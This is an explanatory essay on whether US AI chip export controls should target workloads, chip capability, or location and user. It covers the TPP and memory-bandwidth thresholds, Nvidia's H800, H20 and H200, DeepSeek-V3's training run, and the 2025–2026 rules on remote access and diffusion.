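# Whether chip export controls should target workloads or physical capability

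## What export controls restrict, and what training and inference need from a chip

Export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government's permission before sending certain processors abroad. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022 through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules. These processors are accelerators, chips that perform a machine-learning model's multiplications and additions very fast and in parallel. Developers use them for training and inference. Training sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference runs the trained model to produce answers.

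An operator can train a model on a set of H100s, accelerators that Nvidia released in 2022, and then use the same chips to answer customers' questions with that model. A government that fears what a rival might do with such chips therefore has to choose whether to base its rule on how powerful the chip is, on where it is and who can use it, or on whether it is training a model or only running one.

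Official texts do not always distinguish training a model from running one. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule on chips in overseas data centres, the summary states the aim as making it harder for companies from certain countries to train advanced models, but the background section refers to "training or running". A rule that hinders one may do little to hinder the other.

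### How a US export control works

The main legal authority for US export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The working rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amends by publishing new rules in the Federal Register. BIS tells exporters that their obligations under these regulations depend mainly on what the item is, which country it will end up in, who will use it there and for what.

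The exporter looks up the item in the Commerce Control List, where each entry describes a class of goods, usually by technical properties, and gives the destinations that need a licence. The entry for advanced AI chips has the code 3A090. BIS sorts destinations into country groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the November rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement now also covers two other country groups and, because of the risk that chips will be diverted elsewhere, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction.

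Exporters can still apply to ship a chip that requires a licence. The outcome depends on the licence review policy, which is published and indicates how officials are inclined to decide. Applicants should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial and a licence under a presumption of approval. Under case-by-case review, officials do not indicate an inclination in advance. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set a presumption of denial for 3A090 chips bound for Macau or Group D:5 countries. It set a presumption of approval for the other destinations that then required a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

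The policy for reviewing license applications can matter as much as the list of controlled chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review policy but left entry 3A090 unchanged. It moved a class of chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 (a version of the H100 with faster memory), from presumption of denial to case-by-case review when they go from the United States to China or Macau. The agency expected about 100 more applications a year, since firms are more likely to apply when they might be approved. Among other things, the exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders, and must show that the computing power it sends to China and Macau in a given product will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers.

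Entry 3A090 is a capability control, meaning that it applies to hardware with certain measurable properties, whatever the buyer intends to do with it. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said its new thresholds were meant to catch chips for AI training, but an exporter whose chip exceeded them needed a licence even if the customer would only run a chatbot on it. Not every criterion was strictly physical. The 2023 text exempted chips below a certain processing power if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, so the status of a mid-range gaming card depended partly on how its maker marketed it.

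An end-use control can require a licence for an item that the list alone would not restrict, based on what the exporter knows about how the item will be used. One of the Bureau of Industry and Security's general prohibitions for exporters covers shipments to prohibited end uses and end users, and another forbids proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The first of the chip rules, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), included both a control on advanced chips themselves and an end-use control on certain items intended for a "supercomputer" in China.

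Whether an end-use control applies to an exporter depends on the exporter's "knowledge", a term defined in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*. Knowledge includes positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. It also includes awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts. An exporter therefore cannot protect itself by deliberately not asking questions. But an exporter who was deceived by the buyer and had no reason for suspicion does not have knowledge, so the control does not apply.

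The November 2026 rule applies this mechanism to AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows at the time of the transaction that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. If the data centre takes on such customers later, the change of use can itself require a licence, even if the holder of the chips at that point had no part in the original sale.

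The two types of control need different evidence. A laboratory can check a chip's capability before export, but it cannot determine who the chip's future customers will be. Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample from every shipment against the specifications in the licence application. BIS treats the two types as complementary, and in 2023 it described list-based, end-use and end-user controls as parts of one full set of tools.

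An "end use" in these controls is not the same as a workload. The supercomputer control depended on what kind of machine an item would go into, and the November 2026 control depends mainly on who receives the computing power. Neither requires an exporter to establish whether the machine will train models or run them.

### Training, step by step

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. In the main phase of its training, it learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text.

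In the forward pass, the chips process a batch of text through the model layer by layer, multiplying the numbers that represent the text by each layer's parameters, until the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software computes an error by comparing these probabilities with the tokens that did come next. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers from that error to compute a gradient for every parameter, which is how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Then the chips exchange gradients. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and has processed a different slice of the batch, so the chips average their gradients over the network and every copy makes the same small adjustment. The next step cannot begin until the slowest chip has finished, which is why large training runs depend heavily on the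 links between chips.

The usual approximation for the arithmetic is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token in training. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it computes gradients both for the parameters and for the intermediate results that carry the error down to the layer below. The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, and that computation grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should include only those parameters.

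Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10²³ operations. An H100 has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that peak, a good rate in practice, a single H100 would need about 43 years. A thousand of them would need about 16 days, provided the network can keep them synchronized.

Training a large model can also take more memory than one chip has. Common training methods store about 16 bytes for each parameter, including the parameter itself, its gradient and the running records used to adjust it. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore needs about 480 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80. Engineers have to split even one copy of the model across several chips, which then exchange intermediate results as well as gradients.

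### Inference and its two phases

Inference needs only the forward pass, so the approximation falls to 2 × parameters per token. For the model above, that is 60 billion operations per token, which is trivial for an H100, but the total over many tokens is large. Each token takes a third as much arithmetic in inference as in training, so a model's inference uses more arithmetic than its training did once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it trained on.

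When a user submits a prompt, the model first processes all its tokens together, since they are all available from the start. The chip can therefore use each parameter it fetches from memory for every token. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the 30-billion-parameter model occupies 60 gigabytes. An H100 reads its memory at about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so one pass over the parameters takes about 18 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt takes longer, about 120 milliseconds at peak speed, so arithmetic speed limits how fast the chip can process the prompt.

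The model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip must read all 60 gigabytes again, which still takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only about 0.06 milliseconds. The chip therefore spends nearly all its time reading memory. One user on one H100 can get at most about 56 tokens per second from this model, and doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would barely change that. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads its memory at about 4,800 gigabytes per second. It would process the prompt no faster, but it could generate up to 80 tokens per second.

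Operators can get around the problem by generating answers for many users together, so that one pass over the parameters serves them all. With roughly 300 simultaneous users in this example, the arithmetic would take as long as the memory reads. However, the chip must also store and reread a record of each conversation's earlier tokens, so large batches run into memory limits of their own. Memory bandwidth therefore often limits generation, but whether it does depends on the model, the length of the conversations and the number of users.

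In a data centre, training and inference differ more in degree than in kind. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey by an engineer at the optical-network company Ciena, rates training as bursty in its power draw, with extreme cooling demands and very high network demands. It rates inference as steady in its power draw, with moderate to high cooling demands and high network demands. Training is also harder to move between sites because its chips must stay closely synchronised. These are relative judgements, not measurements. Reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates attempts and then learns from their scores, combines both workloads.

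### How the rules measure a chip

US rules reduce a chip to a few numbers. The most important is total processing performance, or TPP, which measures peak arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined it in 2023 as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, each a multiplication followed by an addition, in trillions per second. The 2 in this formula, like the 2 in the inference formula, counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers usually count them separately already, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet figure by the bit length. For the H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

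TPP counts only the rate for dense matrices. Nvidia also advertises a rate about twice as high for sparse matrices, in which a fixed share of the entries are zeros that the chip can skip. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP applies. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same either way, and a maker gains nothing by quoting a different precision. BIS gives the example of a chip that reaches 4,800, the main threshold of 2023, with either 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

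TPP also adds up across chips, so it can measure whole data centres. The November 2026 rule applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the total for about 760 H100s.

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area, in square millimetres. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only logic dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. BIS added the measure in 2023 to stop buyers getting round a limit on TPP by combining many small chips.

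Neither figure accounts for memory, so an H100 and an H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 can generate text for a single user more than 40 per cent faster. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a limit on memory bandwidth alongside the one on TPP. The rule calls this "total DRAM bandwidth", the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, at which data can pass between the processor and its memory chips. It includes memory chips in the same package as the processor, as in an H100, and those elsewhere on the board.

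Interconnect bandwidth is the total rate at which a chip can exchange data with anything outside its package, across all inputs and outputs and in both directions. For an H100 it is roughly 1,000 gigabytes per second, most of it over Nvidia's own links between accelerators. If a chip reaches some of its memory through an outside link, the definitions require the maker to count that traffic as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Exporters who want case-by-case review must report interconnect bandwidth, and the laboratory must confirm it, but the January 2026 policy sets no limit on it.

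TPP matters most for training and for reading prompts, memory bandwidth for generating text, and interconnect bandwidth for keeping the chips in a large training run synchronized. The arithmetic above does not establish that a regulator could block training without affecting inference by setting the right limit, because large models also need fast links between chips to run, and batching makes text generation depend more on arithmetic speed.

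### Three things a rule could attach to

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists defining chip specifications, verifying a chip's location and classifying workloads as separate open problems. Each corresponds to a different target for an export rule.

A rule can target capability, so that numbers such as TPP decide whether a chip needs a licence, whatever its owner does with it.

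A rule can target location and user, so that the same chip is unrestricted in one place or for one customer but restricted in another place or for another customer. The restricted customer may be one who only uses the chip over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents such remote access as a way around the limits on physical shipment.

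A rule can instead target the workload, for example by permitting inference but forbidding training on the same hardware. US rules so far contain little of this approach. One example is the November 2026 exemption for the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies run.

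## The case for controlling what the hardware can do

People who favour capability controls want to base the rule on what a government can establish before a chip is exported. At that point, an engineer can measure the chip's peak arithmetic performance, its memory bandwidth and its links to other chips. Once the chip is in a data centre abroad, officials depend on what the owner tells them or what investigators can work out.

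Chipmakers usually publish the figures needed to apply a hardware control already, because customers want them too. An exporter can find out whether an H100 needs a licence by multiplying two figures from Nvidia's datasheet, without asking the buyer anything. That is a large advantage where the buyer's answers are unreliable. When a commenter pressed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2023 on the benefits of trade with China, BIS replied that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which ties civilian research to the armed forces, had made it much harder for officials and exporters to identify sales that would serve only civil ends. Another commenter suggested that companies' own compliance programmes reduced the need for new controls, and BIS answered that such programmes implement existing rules and cannot replace them.

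A chip's use can also change after it is sold. An operator can buy accelerators to run a chatbot and load training software onto them a year later, or sell them to somebody who will. A licence that permitted only inference would have to bind every owner for as long as the chip worked. A chip built with slow arithmetic stays slow whoever owns it, so nobody has to monitor it.

Compliance is harder to check when a rule depends on what buyers do with their chips, as a dispute over the Chinese company Tencent illustrates. The 2022 supercomputer control depends on how much computing power a buyer assembles within a given volume. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had probably broken this rule by training its Hunyuan-Large model on a big cluster of H20s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. IFP cited a public code repository that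 mentioned H20s, though only in instructions for fine-tuning (adjusting a model after its main training). It also calculated that a cluster below the legal limit would have needed four to nine months to train the model. The inference is reasonable, but it is still guesswork by outsiders, whereas the H20's processing power can be established without such guesswork.

Choosing the threshold is the weak point of capability controls. Regulators can measure that a chip scores 4,800, but deciding that 4,800 is too high requires a judgment about what people do with such chips. Most US thresholds since October 2022 rest partly on a guess of this kind, and Nvidia designed chips to fall below several of them.

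### October 2022: arithmetic and links together

The main entry in the October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to score at least 4,800 on the measure of computing performance that BIS later refined into TPP, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, narrowly exceeds both, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of about 660 gigabytes per second.

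A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the thresholds for both arithmetic speed and link speed. Pairing them makes sense as a guess about training, which needs fast links to keep the chips synchronised. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow links should struggle in a big training cluster while remaining useful for work that fits on one machine. But the pairing also meant that a maker could avoid the licence requirement by slowing the links and leaving the arithmetic unchanged.

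Nvidia's A800 was an A100 with the links between accelerators slowed from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800, announced in March 2023, kept the H100's full arithmetic performance, but its links were slowed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. According to IFP, Chinese companies could buy the H800 for nearly seven months before the US government told Nvidia, on 23 October 2023, to stop exporting it immediately.

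### What DeepSeek did with the H800

The best-known test of the 2022 guess came from DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published a technical report on the run in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million chip-hours for the main phase, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at the end. The total, 2.788 million chip-hours, is about 57 days on 2,048 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $5.6 million.

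The approximation for training arithmetic gives an idea of how much the slow links hurt:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That averages about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip over the chip-hours of the main phase, or 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak. This is not far below the 40 per cent that counts as good on unrestricted hardware. The 35 per cent somewhat overstates how efficiently the H800s were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high.

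To get this result, DeepSeek's engineers had to design the model so that each token went to at most four machines, schedule communication to run while the chips were computing, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip, or roughly 15 per cent, for moving data.

The run is strong evidence that the interconnect limit did not stop a skilled team from training a model comparable with the leading ones of the day on chips that Nvidia had built to comply with the rule. It is much weaker evidence against capability controls in general, because the 2022 rule left the H800 with all the arithmetic performance of an H100. DeepSeek stated that the figure of 2.788 million chip-hours excludes its earlier research and trial runs, so creating V3 took more computing than that. The run also doesn't show what the company would have built with more or better chips. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief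 executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that bans on advanced chips were, which defenders of the controls take as a sign that the controls work.

### October 2023: arithmetic alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had abandoned the 2022 guess more than a year before DeepSeek published. In October 2023 it explained that some chips outside the rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the limit on transfer rates, but the new control paragraphs list only TPP and performance density. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800, now needed a licence for China, however slow its links.

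A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also fell into the top tier if its performance density was 5.92 or more. This threshold seems to be based on the A100 again, which has a density of about 6.0. Suppose a designer cuts the H100 into four small chips. Each has a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, but each also has a quarter of the silicon, so the density is still about 19 and all four need licences. To avoid the density limit, the designer would have to use much more silicon for the same performance, which makes the computer expensive to build.

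BIS also created a lower tier. It covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS described these chips as less powerful, but good enough for an actor with sufficient resources to train large AI systems, so the tier relied on a guess about the buyer's budget as well as its workload. Exporters could send the chips to China without a full licence if they notified BIS in advance and it raised no objection within 25 days.

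Nvidia responded with the H20, which stayed out of both tiers. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16), just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 line. Its die is the same size as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 line. Because the new thresholds did not cover links or memory, Nvidia could restore the full 900 gigabytes per second between accelerators and fit faster memory than the H100 has.

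| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position against the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 660 | 2,000 | Above both 2022 lines (4,800 and 600) |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 460 | 2,000 | Below the 2022 link line; above the 2023 TPP line (4,800) |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 1,030 | 3,350 | Above both 2022 lines |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | 530 | 3,350 | Below the 2022 link line; above the 2023 TPP line |
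| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 1,030 | 4,000 | Below the 2023 lines (2,400 and 3.2); needs a licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19 | 1,030 | 4,800 | Above the 2023 TPP line; below the January 2026 lines for case-by-case review (21,000 and 6,500) |

The link figures in the table include the chip's standard connection to its host computer as well as Nvidia's own links.

The 2023 controls were based on a guess that a chip with weak arithmetic performance posed little danger, whatever its memory. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance, yet IFP cites an estimate that it is about 20 per cent faster at inference. That may have looked like an acceptable trade-off in 2023. By April 2025, IFP argued, it no longer was, because developers had begun to use inference to generate training data, run reinforcement learning and let finished models reason at length before answering.

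Officials have always known that thresholds become outdated, and in 2023 BIS promised to review the controls regularly, including parameters that might need re-evaluation. Defenders of hardware controls reply to this objection that the limits can be updated. IFP, for example, was among the sharpest critics of the H20 sales, but instead of a rule on workloads it asked BIS to add memory bandwidth to the list of controlled properties, or to restrict data-centre chips that come with high-grade memory attached.

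The difficulty with hardware thresholds is that a company can design a chip to fit a new one in months and sell it until officials notice. Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024 alone, according to estimates that IFP collected.

### The processors that crossed the line by accident

A fixed threshold also catches products it was not meant to cover. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared more than 900 AI chip products with the 2023 thresholds and found that the thresholds covered some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. Tesla's D1, which CSET counts as a CPU, and three models of Tachyum's Prodigy appeared to need a full licence for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors appeared to need the advance notification.

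BIS probably did not intend this. CSET points out that when the agency named the kinds of chip its AI controls were meant to cover, it left out general-purpose processors, although it did name them in a separate anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time. CPUs had come to exceed the threshold because their designers were adding circuits for multiplying matrices. These circuits help avoid the delay of passing data between a CPU and an accelerator, which matters because chatbot users want quick answers.

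For these chips, even the claim that one can read the specification from a datasheet breaks down. CPU makers rarely publish the figure that the threshold needs, so CSET had to calculate it for most of them:

operations per second = operations per core per cycle × number of cores × cycles per second

The last term is ambiguous because a CPU has a base clock speed and a higher "boost" speed, and BIS had not specified which to use. For some chips, CSET also could not find the die area, which is needed to calculate the density and compare it with the limit.

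Exempting CPUs, an obvious fix, would give China more chips for inference, according to CSET, which sets out considerations on both sides. It would also free accelerators to develop new models wherever CPUs took over their inference work. A chip can therefore add to a country's training capacity even if it is never used for training. This is probably the best argument against exempting any "harmless" hardware, and it applies to inference chips in general.

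CSET also expects US designers to comply more cheaply by switching off the matrix circuits in versions for China, much as Intel disabled a vector extension (circuits that perform one operation on many numbers at once) in its 2021 Alder Lake processors. The costs could still be considerable. Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China, and CSET warns that even narrow restrictions could push Chinese customers who fear losing access to American CPUs towards domestic ones.

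Intel first disabled the extension through microcode, low-level software that a maker can update, and only later in the silicon. If a maker lowers a specification in software, somebody may be able to raise it again, so an inspector needs to know how it was lowered as well as its current value. Under the January 2026 policy, exporters who seek case-by-case review must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch.

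### Memory enters the rules

The H20 had shown that the controls lacked a limit on memory, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in two steps. First, its December rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in nearly all advanced AI accelerators. BIS called HBM critical to both training and inference at scale, so this control did not depend on telling the two apart.

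The limit was 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each square millimetre of the stack. As with processors, BIS limited density rather than each stack's total bandwidth so that chipmakers could not get round the rule by using more, smaller stacks. Every stack then in production exceeded the limit, so in effect BIS had controlled the whole product category.

But the new control applied only to HBM shipped separately from a processor. BIS wanted to slow China's efforts to build its own accelerators, which relied on imported memory, and reasoned that the controls on finished chips were enough for memory already packaged with a processor. Those chip controls had no memory limit, so a Chinese company that could not freely import a stack of HBM could still import an H20 containing several. BIS's reasoning was partly sound, because a buyer cannot remove the memory from an H20 and reuse it in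 a Chinese processor, but it holds only if the finished chip is harmless.

The episode also shows how much the effectiveness of a published list depends on timing. IFP reports that news of the planned HBM controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect, and Huawei used that time to stockpile a year's supply.

The US government brought the H20 under control in April 2025 through a letter to Nvidia instead of a published threshold. Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and commitments it could no longer use. The licence requirement depended on measurable properties of the chips, but the government's stated reason for it was the risk that they would end up in a supercomputer in China.

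IFP had made a similar case for stopping the shipments. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would exceed the legal limit for a supercomputer, and that Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million. To stay within the law, the buyers would have had to spread them over nearly 500 separate clusters. The 2,700 figure uses the H20's rate in a reduced-precision format. At its ordinary 32-bit rate, the limit would be closer to 4,500 chips and the buyers would need about 300 clusters, which is still implausible.

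### The problem of quantity

Per-chip thresholds cannot limit how many chips a buyer acquires. Each H20 complied with the thresholds, so an order of 1.3 million did too. In peak arithmetic, that order equalled about 200,000 H100s, roughly the size of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, then the largest AI cluster in the world. In memory bandwidth, it equalled about 1.6 million H100s.

Defenders can partly reply that a limit on performance density makes quantity expensive, because it forces a chipmaker to use a large piece of silicon for a small amount of arithmetic. A buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100. At IFP's figure of about $12,000 each, those would cost about $80,000, before the extra servers, networking and electricity. For a workload that depends on memory, though, the buyer needs fewer H20s than H100s, so this cost disadvantage disappears. How well the limit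 restrains quantity therefore depends on the workload, even though a capability rule was supposed to work regardless of workload.

More recent rules apply directly to total quantities. The January 2026 policy includes a volume cap, and the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres applies above an aggregate TPP threshold.

### January 2026: a ceiling with conditions

In January 2026, BIS loosened the controls by opening case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule introduced memory bandwidth as a criterion, which IFP had proposed nine months earlier as a way to tighten the controls.

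These limits separate one product generation from the next, and their purpose is to keep China behind the United States in computing power. They don't seem to reflect a theory of training or inference, and using a chip for training doesn't change which side of them it falls on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the eligible chips as the H200, its equivalents and anything less advanced, provided they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS gives as an example, is just below them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, is far above them, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

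BIS attached many conditions. The 50 per cent volume cap counts US sales since the product's first commercial shipments, so an older chip that has been sold in the United States for years can qualify for a large allowance, even if few Americans still want it. The laboratory test must take place in the United States, and shipments directly from another country still face a presumption of denial.

Exporters must also confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses. They must describe the customer's physical security and how it screens its own clients, and list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the customer rents out computing power, it needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights (a model's parameters) trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application.

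That last condition would be pointless if BIS expected the chips to be used only for inference. Officials were now trying to control who would receive the trained model, instead of limiting China to hardware that was bad at training.

This fits poorly with the original case for capability controls, because many of the conditions depend on the buyer's promises. Those promises come on top of a ceiling that a laboratory has verified, so even if the buyer breaks every one of them, the damage is limited to what an H200 can do. But that ceiling is now more than four times as high as the 2023 threshold.

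### H20 and H200 sales by December 2026

Sales of the H20 in China never recovered. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government would license the chip for sale there again, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and large orders did not follow.

The US government approved H200 sales to China in very large numbers, but few of the chips had shipped by the summer. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) cites the House Foreign Affairs Committee's count of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. In July, Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported that the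 US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s was in mainland China and Hong Kong.

By then Beijing was the main obstacle, because it wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences. Each company apparently had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter.

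AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200 and the H20, to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a third of IFP's price for the much weaker H20. Nvidia therefore cannot have booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales in that quarter. Several large Chinese internet companies did receive about 10,000 H200s each.

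US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster. The H200s stored there have therefore already been exported under the US licensing system, and a Chinese import control keeps them out of mainland data centres.

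## The case for controlling where chips are and who uses them

A Chinese company can train a model on chips outside China. An engineer in Hangzhou who rents H100s in Malaysia can do almost anything with them that an engineer at the data centre can. Most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the data centre, so the customer's connection has to carry fairly little. DeepSeek-V3's training text would come to about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about 13 hours. The finished parameters, at one byte each, could be sent back over the same connection in about nine minutes.

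The case for basing a rule on location and user is that the US government worries about certain companies commanding large amounts of computing power, and a chip's specifications do not determine who commands it. An H100 has the same total processing performance in Virginia, Johor or Shenzhen. If a government only stops Chinese companies from buying H100s, those companies can still rent them abroad or buy them from a middleman who has moved them across a border.

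Supporters of this approach do not have to decide whether training or inference is more dangerous, because a company without computing power can do neither. The approach also allows allies to buy the best chips, whereas a limit on capability that applied everywhere would deny those chips to everyone. US rules have always combined limits on capability with limits on location and user, and the dispute is over how far the government should track chips after they are sold.

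### How renting stayed outside the rules

Export law developed around things that cross borders. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion (a written answer about how its rules apply to a particular case) concluding that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that a data centre could therefore offer remote access to customers in places where shipping them the same chips would have required a licence. BIS likewise saw no export when foreigners used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

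This made sense when the main fear was that a buyer would take the hardware to a weapons laboratory or copy its design. Someone who rents a computer gets only the results of its calculations, but the result of a training run is a trained model, which the customer can download and keep.

Congress could close the gap by giving BIS authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, warned cloud providers to expect more work checking customers and documenting individual transactions. The bill had not become law by early December.

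BIS could already attach conditions to chip exports. Under its January 2026 policy on H200-class chips, the buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026), but this binds only companies that apply for such a licence. In November, BIS issued a rule applying the same approach to data centres around the world. The rule regulates the shipment of the physical chip, and whether the exporter needs a licence depends on what it knows about who will rent the chip. BIS still does not treat the rental itself as an export. Wiley Rein reads the rule as considerably narrowing the old position without fully overturning it.

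### The AI Diffusion Rule

An earlier attempt to control location relied on national quotas. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on 15 January, in the last week of the Biden administration. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, while Macau and the arms-embargoed countries remained almost entirely cut off. The rest of the world, including India, Poland and Switzerland, got quotas.

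For most countries in the middle tier, the cap was about 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Smaller orders did not count against the cap, under a licence exception that let each company import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. To use the exception, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, the recipient had to certify its compliance beforehand, and BIS had to receive notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. Data centre operators that passed a security review could exceed the national caps. The rule also controlled the unpublished parameters of the most advanced closed models.

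When officials cannot find out who will use the chips in a country, a national cap keeps any leak small by limiting how many chips go there. But it also restricts customers who have done nothing wrong. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that officials had written the rule without formally consulting the industry, and disputed their claim that it would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected.

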